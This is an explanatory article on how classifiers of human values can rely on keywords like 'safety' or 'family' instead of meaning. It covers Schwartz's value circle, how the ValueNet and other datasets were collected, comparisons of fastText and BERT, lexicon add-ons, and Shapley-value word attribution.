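# Keyword shortcuts in models that classify human values

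## What value classifiers predict and what counts as a keyword shortcut

A value classifier is a model that assigns a short text a label or score for one or more human values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. Some are fairly small language models trained on texts that people have labeled. Others are general-purpose chat models given definitions of the values and instructions to rate the text. Many use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten values or his later list of nineteen. A long-standing worry is that a classifier's output may depend more on whether a text contains a word like "family", "money" or "safety" than on what the text describes.

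The model in *VALUENET* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) has the usual format. It takes one sentence about everyday life, preceded by a tag that names a value, and outputs a value score between −1 and +1. Human annotators had judged how each sentence bears on the value, answering "yes", "no" or "unrelated", and those answers became +1, −1 and 0. The model runs once per value, so each sentence gets ten scores. Qiu and colleagues interpret the score as desirability, meaning that people who hold the value should find a higher-scoring action more attractive.

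Some value classifiers use other output formats. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) have the classifier answer yes or no for each of nineteen values, so a sentence may be labeled with none, one or several. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) prompt a language model to return 0, 0.5 or 1 for each value, where 0.5 means a partial signal.

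Social scientists use these models to analyze more text than any team could read. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) applied theirs to posts and comments from 11,616 Reddit forums and found a very negative stance towards conformity in the forums Vegan and AbolishTheMonarchy. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) relates value labels from a language model to persuasion on ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Qiu and colleagues used value scores as a reward when they trained a chatbot on persona-based conversations. A value score can also steer an agent that chooses among actions, in which case a misread word can lead the agent to choose the wrong one.

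### Schwartz's values and moral foundations

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance from person to person and guide people's lives. Values differ from one another in their underlying goals.

| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently: choosing, creating, exploring |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
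| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Personal success through competence, by society's standards |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, of relationships and of oneself |
| Conformity | Holding back acts that would upset others or break social rules |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion |
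| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is close to |
| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. The table lists them in that order, so the last value, universalism, is next to the first, self-direction, on the circle. Tradition and conformity share one wedge. Neighbouring values have similar motives, so the same act can usually serve both achievement and power, for example. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as when seeking novelty undermines old customs. Overall, the circle sets openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement (roughly, pursuing one's own interests) against self-transcendence (roughly, concern for other people's interests).

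The circle matters for judging errors because a classifier can confuse two neighbouring values without badly misreading the sentence. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) gives an example from a system that looks up value definitions while labelling political texts. For a sentence about the duties of a national defence force, the lookup returned the right definition, societal security, along with the closest alternative, personal security. Because the two values are so similar, this is a much smaller mistake than scoring a sabotaged alarm as good for security.

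Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists, is a second framework that often appears in this research. It explains moral judgement through a handful of innate intuitive systems that each culture builds on in its own way. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) uses the five classic pairs of virtue and vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. A 2023 revision of the theory split fairness into equality and proportionality. The foundations describe what people find right and wrong, whereas Schwartz's ten values describe what people want out of life, and several of those values, such as hedonism, have no obvious moral content. A test of a moral-foundations model is therefore only indirect evidence about a value classifier, but the two kinds of model are similar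 enough for that evidence to be useful.

### Relevance, polarity and priority

Borenstein and colleagues instructed their annotators that the sentence "I never went to church" expresses tradition, with a negative stance towards it. Relevance is whether a situation bears on a value, and polarity is whether it promotes or harms that value. Neither is enough to determine a person's value priorities, such as how much they care about tradition compared with pleasure.

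Some systems predict relevance and polarity separately. Borenstein and colleagues trained one model to estimate the probability that a text expresses each of the ten values. A second model estimates the stance only where that probability exceeds 0.5. Yeste and Rosso predict only whether a value is present. Their benchmark records whether a sentence presents a value as attained or constrained, but they merge the two into a single label. A sentence about gaining safety and a sentence about losing it then have the same correct label, so the word "safety" is a far better guide to presence than to a signed score, which also depends on polarity.

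A single score from −1 to +1 runs relevance and polarity together, and its middle is ambiguous. Qiu and colleagues trained several of their models to minimise squared error, and under squared error the best output is the average of the labels the model should expect:

value score = P(promotes) − P(harms)

An irrelevant sentence scores 0 if the model gives "unrelated" a probability of 1. A sentence also scores 0 if the model gives it an even chance of promoting or harming security, although it may matter a great deal to security and only the direction is uncertain.

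In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) refuse to average presence labels with signed ones because criticism of a value can show strong presence and negative direction at once. They ran five scorers on the same free-text answers from language models and used one of them, a classifier that detects presence, as the reference. The other two presence scorers ranked the values much as the reference did, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.98, while the two signed scorers reached only 0.31 and 0.46. Part of that gap may not be due to sign, because all three presence scorers use the same underlying type of model. Even so, switching from one kind of scorer to the other is likely to change the results.

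Priority belongs to a person or an agent, so no classifier can find it in a description of a situation. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, writes that values influence action when they are relevant in the context and important to the actor. Poole and Jahanbakhsh turn nearly the same idea into a formula for tailoring advice:

s = u × r

Here r is the relevance of a value to the user's question (0, 0.5 or 1), and u is the weight the user gives that value in a questionnaire, relative to the user's own average. An invented user with weights of +0.9 for security, −0.6 for stimulation and +1.1 for power asks whether to leave a steady job for a year of sailing. Security and stimulation are relevant (r = 1), and power is not (r = 0). The products are 0.9, −0.6 and 0, so security ranks highest even though the user cares more about power in general. Any mistake in r carries over to the product.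 If an incidental "safety" in another question raised the relevance of security from 0 to 1, this user would get advice built around security even though the question didn't involve it.

### Mention and endorsement

Here, mention means naming a value, and endorsement means describing or recommending conduct that serves it. "Our company puts safety first" mentions safety without describing anyone acting on it. "He wore the harness even on the low roof" endorses safety without using the word.

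Linguists and philosophers make a related distinction between using a word and mentioning it, for example to quote somebody else. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that even recent language models failed to make this distinction, and that detectors of hate speech and misinformation therefore flagged people who were quoting harmful claims to refute them. Value classifiers that rely on keywords can make the same kind of mistake.

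Designers of value ratings seem to expect keyword shortcuts. The rating prompt in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) instructs the rater to judge whether a value shows in a response's intent, actions or attitudes, and not to rely on phrases like "I value". *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses working definitions with exclusions, refined by comparing the automatic rater with human annotators. Two of these exclusions guard against choosing a label because of an obvious word. Trying something new doesn't count as stimulation unless excitement or challenge is itself the aim, and comfort doesn't count as hedonism unless enjoyment is the main goal.

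Even with these definitions, it can be hard to tell whether an error comes from a keyword shortcut. Among the errors of their polarity model, Borenstein and colleagues list a comment about crypto traders who use the war to make money, which the commenter calls a new low. The model scored it as positive towards power. The traders are after wealth, which is a means to power, but the commenter condemns them for it. Under the annotators' instructions, a sentence counts as positive if it expresses the value positively or describes a situation where the value is maintained. By the second criterion, the model's answer is at least arguable. The word "money" may have misled the model, or the model may have scored the traders' conduct while the annotators scored the commenter's attitude. One example isn't enough to tell which.

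### When a keyword becomes a shortcut

A classifier can legitimately use a keyword as evidence of a value, as long as the rest of the sentence can outweigh it. Suppose one in ten sentences in a collection serves the value of security, but eight in ten of those containing "safety" do. Someone who saw only that word would be right to guess security, and a classifier that ignored it would lose useful information.

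A keyword shortcut is a learned rule that predicts a value label from a word and fails when the word's presence or absence doesn't match the text's meaning. The crudest version uses a value lexicon, which is a list of words assigned to a value. It gives +1 if the text contains a listed word and 0 otherwise. In the imagined collection, this rule is right about 80% of the "safety" sentences, which could look respectable in a table of results. It fails on the other 20% and on sentences that serve security without using a listed word.

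The table sets the rule beside the judgement of an ordinary reader, on invented sentences.

| | Sentence | Value | Keyword rule | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | She checked the gas line before the children went to bed. | Security | 0 | +1 |
| (b) | He switched off the safety alarm so the shift would finish early. | Security | +1 | −1 |
| (c) | The safety manual is on the second shelf. | Security | +1 | 0 |
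| (d) | She took unpaid leave to nurse her family through the flu. | Benevolence | +1 | +1 |
| (e) | He emptied the family account and left without a word. | Benevolence | +1 | −1 |
| (f) | He used the money to buy a controlling share in the firm. | Power | +1 | +1 |
| (g) | She gave the money away and resigned from the board. | Power | +1 | −1 |

In (a) the rule misses a value that is plainly there. This is probably common in real text. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) describes value cues as often subtle or implicit, especially in technocratic or institutional language, and sometimes clear only from the surrounding sentences. In (c) the rule mistakes a mention of a value for an endorsement. The error in (b) is the most serious of the three because the rule finds the right value but reverses its sign.

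"Family" and "money" are less closely tied to a single value than "safety" is. Schwartz defines security partly as safety, but no value on his list is defined as family. The table links "family" to benevolence because family members are the people one is closest to, while Borenstein and colleagues' instructions use "family comes first for her" as a positive example of tradition. "Money" fits power through control over resources, but a sentence about savings could equally concern security. A model that relies on either word may therefore link it to a different value from the one a critic has in mind, so the word lists in any test need checking for this.

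Trained models rarely follow the table's all-or-nothing rule. If a model scores a straightforward safety sentence at +0.9 and (b) at +0.2, the switched-off alarm has probably lowered the score, but not enough to make it negative. Correct answers can also come from surface cues, which are features of the wording that a model can use without interpreting the situation. Sentence (a) contains no security keyword, but "gas" and "children" might appear often in training sentences about security, and a model could get (a) right from those words. It could get (b) right by treating "switched off" as a bad sign wherever it occurs. A series of sentences that vary the wording and the meaning separately is therefore a much better test than a single sentence.

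Readers often disagree about which values a text expresses, though all of this assumes they agree. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators picked the most prominent of the ten values in short Russian texts, with two annotators per text. The two chose the same value 62.4% of the time. Forcing a single choice understates their agreement, since a text can express two values at once, and for 95% of the texts at least one of the two agreed with the reference label. For *Whose Values?* (2025), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected 1,079 people's ratings of 5,211 social media posts and found low agreement overall. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw concern for all people in it and nobody saw tradition, but they split over humility.

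Polarity is no easier to label consistently. In Borenstein and colleagues' data, two annotators agreed well on the polarity of hedonism and stimulation (a kappa of 0.77 for each, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but their agreement on self-direction was worse than chance (−0.27). When a classifier disagrees with a human label about self-direction, a keyword shortcut is therefore only one possible explanation, and perhaps not the most likely. Sentences like (b) are a better place to look for shortcuts, because few readers would disagree about the switched-off alarm.

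## How the training data were collected and how well word counting does on them

Qiu and colleagues began building ValueNet, the dataset on which they trained their value classifier, by searching Social Chemistry 101 for words connected with each of Schwartz's ten values. Social Chemistry 101 is a large collection of everyday situations and social norms that Maxwell Forbes and colleagues published in 2020. Qiu's team reduced words to their stems before matching, so a keyword like "clean" would also find "cleaning" and "cleaned". The finished dataset has 21,374 scenarios of about twelve words each.

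The keywords came from three sources. Some came directly from Schwartz's definitions (his entry for security includes "clean" and "family security"). Datamuse, an online word-finding service, added words that people associate with those. The rest are neighbours of the original keywords in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words that appear in similar contexts are close together. Opposites such as "safe" and "dangerous" are often neighbours because they occur in similar sentences. This step may therefore have helped to bring in situations that harm a value as well as ones that serve it. People then checked the final list.

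Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled the scenarios. Each worker saw three worked examples and the definition of one value, which stayed on screen, then had to answer a practice question correctly before starting. Every survey of ten questions included two hidden checks, drawn from 100 scenarios that two doctoral students had labelled identically. Of 681 workers, 443 passed. Four workers judged each scenario, answering "yes", "no" or "unrelated".

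The workers agreed 64.9% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48 (a version of kappa for more than two raters). That is moderate agreement, so Qiu and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which at least three of the four workers gave the same answer. This removes a lot of noise, though less than one might think. If four workers each pick one of three answers at random, the chance that three or more of them agree is

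3 × [4 × (1/3)³ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁴] = 1/3

so about a third of purely arbitrary items would get through.

The filter may also have removed some of the sentences that would teach a model most about keywords. When a sentence mentions safety but describes something else, some workers may label it based on the word and others based on the situation. If they split two-two, the filter drops the sentence. It is hard to say how often this happened.

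### What a keyword search leaves out

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 situations, and 500 of them relate to security. A security keyword appears in 200 of those 500 and in 300 of the 9,500 unrelated situations.

| | Keyword | No keyword | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears on security | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Doesn't bear on security | 300 | 9,200 | 9,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

A keyword search returns the 500 texts in the "Keyword" column. Fewer than 300 of them bear on security, and the search misses 300 other situations that do, such as someone checking the gas line before bed.

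There are still good reasons to collect data this way. Of 500 texts picked at random, about 25 would bear on security, while 500 texts found by the search include 200 that do, for the same labelling cost. The other 300 contain a keyword but don't express the value, and a random sample of 500 would include only about 15 texts like that. A model trained on the search results therefore gets plenty of evidence that a keyword isn't sufficient, but none about whether a keyword is necessary.

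A test set drawn the same way can't reveal the problem. For example, one model might classify every text correctly, while another classifies texts with a keyword correctly and returns 0 for the rest. If 50 of the 500 texts were held back for testing, both models would get all 50 right. On the whole collection, the second model would find only 200 of the 500 situations that matter. Accuracy on the whole collection would mostly hide this, because the second model would still be right about 9,700 of the 10,000 texts.

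The gap is easy to check for. Someone who labelled 500 random texts from the "No keyword" column would expect to find about 16 that bear on security, enough for a rough estimate that the search had missed 300. Qiu and colleagues report no such check, so the real numbers for ValueNet are unknown. Their keyword lists were broad, with associated words and vector neighbours as well as Schwartz's own terms, so their search probably missed a smaller share than the one in my invented example. But it must have missed some texts, those describing relevant situations without any of the usual words.

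### One value per scenario

In use, the model of Qiu and colleagues scores every sentence on all ten values, but each scenario in its training data, ValueNet, seems to be labelled for only one. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) report this in *MoVa*, a collection of datasets and prompts for classifying morals and values. This is consistent with the totals that Qiu and colleagues give, which are 21,374 scenarios and 21,374 labelled samples. Labelling every scenario for all ten values would take 213,740 judgements, so the labels cover a tenth of the possible pairs of scenario and value.

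The labelled tenth is probably not random. Qiu and colleagues seem to have asked workers about the value whose keyword had been used to find the scenario, though they don't say so explicitly. The released files could confirm this inference. If it is right, nearly every scenario should contain a keyword for the value it was labelled for, and a scenario that also contains another value's keyword should usually have no label for that other value. Some cases will be unclear because Schwartz's lists overlap. For example, "responsible" appears under both benevolence and conformity.

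If the inference is right, every security question in training came with a sentence containing a security keyword. In use, the model also has to answer security questions about sentences collected under hedonism and about chat messages that nobody selected by keyword. The only training sentences labeled 0 for security would be those that contain a security keyword but are about something else, so the model would never have seen a 0 for an ordinary sentence with no connection to security.

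A model in this position might plausibly fall back on general pleasantness, scoring agreeable sentences above zero under every tag and disagreeable ones below. There is a hint of this in Qiu and colleagues' plots of all ten scores for a few sentences. For "I forgot how to be happy", the plot is small all round, with no value standing out. They say the model predicts overall polarity pretty well but could be better at telling the values apart. Another sentence, "I miss mom", scores high for benevolence, which suits its meaning but would also follow from a simple link between "mom" and benevolence.

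### Word counting against language models

Qiu and colleagues compared their language models with fastText, a simple text classifier that averages one learned vector per word and feeds the average to a linear model. In its basic form, fastText ignores word order. It can learn that "not" is a bad sign in general, but not which word it applies to. BERT is a pretrained language model that represents each word in the context of the whole sentence. If the labels depended mostly on how words combine, BERT should perform much better than fastText.

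Qiu and colleagues released three versions of the data. For the balanced version, they removed some of the negative and unrelated scenarios from benevolence, the largest group. For the augmented version, they took scenarios on which the workers had disagreed, labelled them "unrelated" and added them back. The F1 score in the table combines two shares: how many of the texts that a model gives a label really have it, and how many of the texts with that label the model finds.

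| Data | Model | F1, harms (−1) | F1, unrelated (0) | F1, promotes (+1) | Accuracy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fastText | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Original | BERT | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Original | BART | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Balanced | fastText | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Balanced | BERT | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
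| Augmented | fastText | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Augmented | BERT | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

BERT is three percentage points more accurate than fastText on the original data and two points less accurate on the balanced data. Neither gap is large, since the standard error of an accuracy near 0.6 is about one point with the original version's 2,138 test scenarios. On the augmented data, BERT has a clear lead of six points.

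Neither model performs very well. The precision and recall figures imply that about half of the original test scenarios are negative, a third unrelated and a little under a fifth positive, so labelling every scenario negative would give an accuracy close to 0.5. Most of fastText's improvement over that comes from individual words, and BERT's improvement is only slightly larger.

The much wider gap in squared error (0.66 for fastText against 0.39 for BERT) is probably mostly due to output format. BERT is trained to minimise squared error, so it can give an in-between score like −0.2, while fastText has to pick a class. Always answering −0.3, whatever the text, would get a squared error of around 0.6 on this mix of labels, which is better than fastText's. The results for BART, another language model, also fit this explanation. Qiu and colleagues trained it to pick one of the three classes,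 and it has the highest accuracy in the table but a worse squared error than BERT.

If fastText's squared error does come from whole-number answers, it also gives a rough count of reversed signs. A miss by one step adds 1 to the total and a reversal adds 4. With 42% of the answers wrong and b for the share of reversals,

0.66 = (0.42 − b) + 4b, so b = 0.08

About 8 in 100 scenarios would then get the opposite sign from the workers' label. These are the errors that matter most when a system acts on the score, and the same estimate for BART, a good language model, is only slightly lower, at about 6 in 100.

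BART's printed F1 of 0.00 on the negative class can't be right, because a model that missed every negative scenario would classify at most half of the test set correctly, and BART gets 67%. The most likely explanation is that some figures are in the wrong columns. An accuracy of 67% is quite possible if the figures under "unrelated" belong to the negative scenarios and those under "promotes" belong to the unrelated ones. The results for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that the table above leaves out, are also odd, because every figure is the same for the original and balanced data. It seems wise not to rely much on small differences in these results.

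The weak scores on "unrelated" are easier to believe. On the original data, fastText and BERT both have an F1 of about 0.5 for this class, possibly because of the keyword search. The unrelated scenarios contain a keyword for the value just as the related ones do, so the keyword is little help in separating them. The augmented version raises these scores, but it also gives a label of 0 to scenarios the workers disagreed on, so the model learns to treat disagreement and irrelevance as the same thing.

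### How much a near-tie can show

The near-tie between fastText and BERT shows that a model can nearly match BERT's accuracy on this test set with hardly any information about how words combine. That makes the test set a weaker measure of understanding. It is weaker evidence about BERT itself, because two models can get similar scores for different reasons. With accuracies of 0.58 and 0.61, both models could be right on as many as 58 of every 100 scenarios or as few as 19. If BERT is right on many scenarios that fastText gets wrong, it is probably using information that fastText can't. The published averages don't show how often this happens.

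Label noise could also produce a near-tie. If many labels are arbitrary, no model can predict them, and a model with real understanding scores about the same as a word counter. Some support comes from Chen and colleagues, who prompted DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model far larger than BERT, to label ValueNet's test scenarios without training it on the dataset. Its accuracy was only 0.64.

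But noise alone probably doesn't explain scores this low. Take a pessimistic case in which every scenario is either perfectly clear, so that all four workers agree, or so unclear that each of them guesses. To produce 64.9% agreement between pairs of workers, just over half of the scenarios would have to be guesswork. A third of those would survive the filter, and they would make up about 27% of the final dataset. A perfect reader would get the clear scenarios right and a third of the others:

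0.73 + 0.27 × 1/3 = 0.82

So a model should be able to score well above 0.61. This calculation is crude and leaves out errors that the workers share. If most workers answered from the keyword, their labels would agree, and a word counter would score well by reproducing their shortcut. DeepSeek-V3 might also lose points by applying Schwartz's definitions differently from the crowd. Still, the shortfall seems too large for careless workers to explain.

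### Why a predictive word is suspect

Some theorists would object to the labels' dependence on single words even if every label were correct. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label on its own. Their example is "amazing" in a review. It usually goes with praise, but negation or sarcasm can turn it around, so a competent reader has to look at the context every time. In their ideal dataset with k labels,

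P(label | word) = 1/k

for every word and every label. They count any departure from this as an artifact of how people wrote or selected the data.

They turn the idea into a simple test. If a word occurs in n texts and a share p of those have a certain label, then

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

measures how far the word departs from the expected share p₀. Suppose there are two equally common labels and 60% of the texts containing "family" are positive. With 25 such texts, z is 1, which could easily be chance. With 2,500 it is 10, which could not. Collecting more data in the same way therefore doesn't wash out a slight bias in the selection. It gives a model more reason to learn it.

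ValueNet would need a different p₀ because about half of its labels are negative. With a p₀ of one third, even "the" would appear to predict a negative label. A fairer p₀ would be each label's overall share within a value. With that change, the test could show which words would be most useful to a model as shortcuts, but not whether the model uses them.

The ideal is debatable, since a keyword can be legitimate evidence of a value. Gardner and colleagues describe what a dataset needs in order to test understanding, and real text need not look like that. Their argument is much stronger for polarity, because a word like "safety" is a poor guide to it. A model trained on a dataset in which "safety" nearly always comes with +1 would learn a rule that fails on sentences about a disabled safety alarm.

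### Other ways to collect value data

A keyword search does less harm if annotators then separate real uses of a keyword from incidental ones. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Moralization Corpus* for moralizing, which they define as appealing to moral values to back a demand. The task is related to classifying values, but their labels follow moral foundations, not Schwartz's values. They began with 130 German words, such as "freedom" and "guilt", and used words that tend to occur nearby to expand the list into a dictionary of 3,000 entries. They then searched seven kinds of text, including parliamentary debates, court reports and Wikipedia discussions, for five-sentence passages containing at least one entry.

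Two annotators with a background in linguistics decided whether each passage moralized or merely used the word, and they agreed well (a kappa of 0.71). One published example makes a moral demand by attacking a mayor for keeping quiet about child poverty while spending on prestige projects. Its counterpart also contains the phrase "child poverty", but only describes researchers who collected data on it.

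Most of the 11,503 passages in the corpus are neutral. Only 18% of the training passages moralize, so a rule that treated every dictionary word as a sign of moralizing would be wrong about four times in five. That figure may overstate the rule's errors, because 45% of the test passages moralize. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a more careful check of the test set, in which three experts reviewed the passages first judged neutral and found 278 more that moralize. Even in the test set, most passages are neutral. The dictionary also includes words that are only sometimes moral, which makes the rule look worse than it would with a stricter list. Like ValueNet, the corpus cannot show how many moralizing passages contain none of the dictionary's 3,000 entries.

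Annotating whole documents avoids the keyword search. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024*, a shared task also known as ValueEval'24, used roughly 3,000 texts of 400 to 800 words each from a multilingual collection of news articles and political manifestos. According to *Values ML*, the preprint that introduced the collection, specialists in the study of values annotated and curated it. Wherever a text expressed a value, the annotators marked the shortest span that conveyed it and assigned one or more of Schwartz's nineteen values.

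The English version has 74,231 sentences, about half of which express at least one value, according to *Human Values in a Single Sentence*. The other half are ordinary sentences that nobody chose for their vocabulary, so they provide the ordinary examples with no value that ValueNet lacks. Sentences that express security without using a security word are also labelled, so a model that misses them scores lower. In the annotation guidelines, for example, "We should be happy and satisfied with what we have" counts as humility, whereas a word counter would probably label it hedonism.

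This approach has its own drawbacks. Societal security, one of the most common values, appears in only 8 or 9% of sentences, and several values appear in fewer than 3%, so annotators have to read a lot of text to find each useful example. About 90% of the sentences come from news, where hedonism rarely appears. Only about 14% were originally in English, and the rest are machine translations from eight other languages. A translation program may translate several different phrases into the same standard English word, which could make keywords look more or less reliable than they are in the originals.

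Luo, Lam and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach to ValueNet in *ValuePilot* and tried to keep value words out of the data. They had GPT-4 write scenarios around chosen values and told it not to mention the values explicitly. For curiosity and safety, for instance, it might describe an agent deciding whether to explore an unknown area. GPT-4 also wrote ten actions for each scenario and scored each action from −1 to +1 on every chosen value. The dataset covers curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness rather than Schwartz's values.

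In a filtering step, language models identified the values again from the text alone, and the pipeline dropped scenarios and actions that introduced values not on the original list. People then reviewed the rest for coherence and realism, which left 11,938 scenarios with 100,255 actions. A small network trained on this data came within 0.2 of the reference score 66.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the best general-purpose model that Luo and colleagues prompted.

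Leaving out the value's name removes the most obvious keyword, but a model could still learn other surface cues. For example, GPT-4 may use "unknown" or "explore" whenever the value is curiosity. The filter might encourage such cues, because it keeps scenarios whose values a language model can easily recognise, and stock phrases make values easier to recognise. Some of the trained network's lead over the general-purpose models may come from having learned GPT-4's scoring habits, since it was trained on thousands of GPT-4's scores and they were not.

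Leaving out value words also gives a model little practice with sentences that contain "safety" but are about something else. The model will have learned a lot about the word in pretraining, and the new data do not correct any misleading associations. Most or all of ValueNet's texts contain the keyword, while few or none of ValuePilot's scenarios do. To learn how little the keyword itself should count, a model would need both kinds of text for the same value, with meaning varied separately from wording.

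### Adding word lists to a language model

Another way to test how much value words matter is to give them to a model explicitly and see whether its score improves. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* does this on the ValueEval'24 corpus with DeBERTa, a language model of roughly BERT's size. For each sentence, the researchers calculated the share of its words in each category of a lexicon, compressed these shares into a short vector and attached it to DeBERTa's own representation. The lexicons they tried included a list of Schwartz value words, lists for moral foundations, and LIWC-22, a widely used dictionary of psychological word categories.

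The score was macro-F1, which averages F1 over the nineteen values, so rare values count as much as common ones. DeBERTa reached 0.315 alone, 0.320 with LIWC-22, and 0.316 with a dictionary of moral justifications. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* treats the 0.005 gain from LIWC-22 as inconclusive, because the sign changed in at least one of the three training runs (p = 0.32). Letting the model assign a value at a probability lower than 0.5 had already raised its score from 0.282 to 0.315, a larger gain that appeared in every run.

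The paper's explanation is that the lexicons help least with the values DeBERTa classifies worst, which are abstract and expressed in many different ways, so word lists find little to match. DeBERTa already does best on tradition and on protecting nature, which have distinctive vocabularies, so word lists add little there either. The lexicons may also work less well on machine-translated text than on the English they were made for.

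Chen and colleagues got a similar result with moral foundations. They added lists of related words to a language model's prompt, told it to take them into account, and found no significant improvement on tweets, news and Reddit comments. One list had 88 words on which three published dictionaries agree. They built another by scoring words, adding a point each time a word appeared in a sentence that a dictionary classified correctly and the language model did not, and subtracting a point when only the model was correct.

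This procedure removed 33 of the 88 words and added 44 new ones. The removed words include "care" from the list for care, "justice" from the list for fairness and "family" from the list for loyalty. In sentences with those words, the language model was right and word counting wrong more often than the reverse. The most obvious keywords can evidently be among the least reliable, perhaps because people use them so freely.

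Chen and colleagues also fitted a classifier whose only input is which dictionary words are present, to combine its output with the language model's. Its weights show that learned word rules can be arbitrary. For fairness, "steal" has a weight of +1.395 and "stealing" has −0.285. No theory of fairness would distinguish the two words, and the difference presumably comes from the sentences in which each happened to occur.

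These experiments don't show whether language models rely on keywords. If DeBERTa has already learned to associate "church" with tradition, a separate count of church words gives it no new information, so its score doesn't change. The score also wouldn't change if the model ignored the word and understood the sentence. Distinguishing these explanations requires examining how the model uses the words already in its input.

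## Which words move the score, and what happens on new topics

Word attribution gives each word in a text a number for how far it moved the model's score. A widely used version relies on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part. Word attribution uses the same method to divide the model's score among the words.

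### Shapley values for a three-word phrase

Suppose a value classifier scores the phrase "disabled safety alarm" for security. The calculation starts by running the classifier on every combination of the three words.

| Words kept | Security score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| disabled | 0 |
| safety | +0.6 |
| alarm | +0.3 |
| safety, alarm | +0.9 |
| disabled, safety | −0.6 |
| disabled, alarm | −0.3 |
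| disabled, safety, alarm | −0.9 |

This classifier scores the phrase correctly. It counts "safety" and "alarm" as favoring security, and "disabled" reverses the sign of the words it appears with.

The next step is to add the words one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and record how much each added word changes the score.

| Order of arrival | disabled | safety | alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
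| disabled, safety, alarm | 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| disabled, alarm, safety | 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| safety, disabled, alarm | −1.2 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| safety, alarm, disabled | −1.8 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| alarm, disabled, safety | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| alarm, safety, disabled | −1.8 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

For a text of n words, the same average is

φ(w) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and w) − v(S) ]

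where v is the model's score, S runs over every set of words that leaves out w, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before w. The Shapley values always add up to the score of the whole text minus the score of an empty one, here −0.9.

"Safety" gets a Shapley value of 0 even though the classifier depends on it, because its positive and negative contributions cancel. A much simpler model that scores −0.9 for any text containing "disabled" and ignores the other two words would have the same three Shapley values. The first model scores "safety alarm" at +0.9 and the second scores it at 0, but the attributions for the original phrase don't show this difference.

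A 19-word tweet has 524,288 combinations of kept and deleted words, so software usually has to estimate the values. Deleting words also leaves broken text of a kind that was rare in the model's training data, so some of the averaged scores may be odd.

### Tomea's word lists

Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023), in *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, used a method they call Tomea, which uses Shapley values to compare the words that classifiers rely on across topics. They applied it to classifiers of moral foundations, so the results are indirect evidence about value classifiers. The models are versions of BERT, an old language model.

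The data were 35,108 tweets on seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 US presidential election, the MeToo movement, Hurricane Sandy, and hate speech. Between three and eight people had labelled each tweet for ten moral elements, the virtue and the vice of each of the five foundations. Liscio and colleagues trained one model per topic and estimated the impact of every word in every tweet on the model's score for each element. They merged forms of the same word, such as singular and plural, and added up each word's impacts over all the tweets on the topic. This gave 70 word lists, one for each element in each topic.

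To compare two lists, they first converted the impacts to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a word lies above or below the average of its list. The distance between two topics for one moral element is then

m-distance = √( Σ (a − b)² ) / n

where a and b are a word's z-scores on the two topics and the sum runs over the n words that both lists contain. A single distance between two topics combines all ten elements:

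d-distance = √( m₁² + m₂² + … + m₁₀² )

The 21 d-distances, multiplied by 100, range from 4.62 (the election and Hurricane Sandy) to 6.84 (All Lives Matter and hate speech). All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter are close, at 4.64.

Dividing by n makes these distances harder to interpret. The square root in the m-distance grows roughly with √n, so dividing it by n makes the distance shrink as the shared vocabulary grows. Liscio and colleagues wanted topics that share many words to have smaller distances. But if one pair of topics shares twice as many words as another and the weights agree equally well, its distance will be smaller by a factor of about 1.4. The largest d-distance is only 1.5 times the smallest, so much of the variation could come from how many words the topics share rather than from how the models use them.

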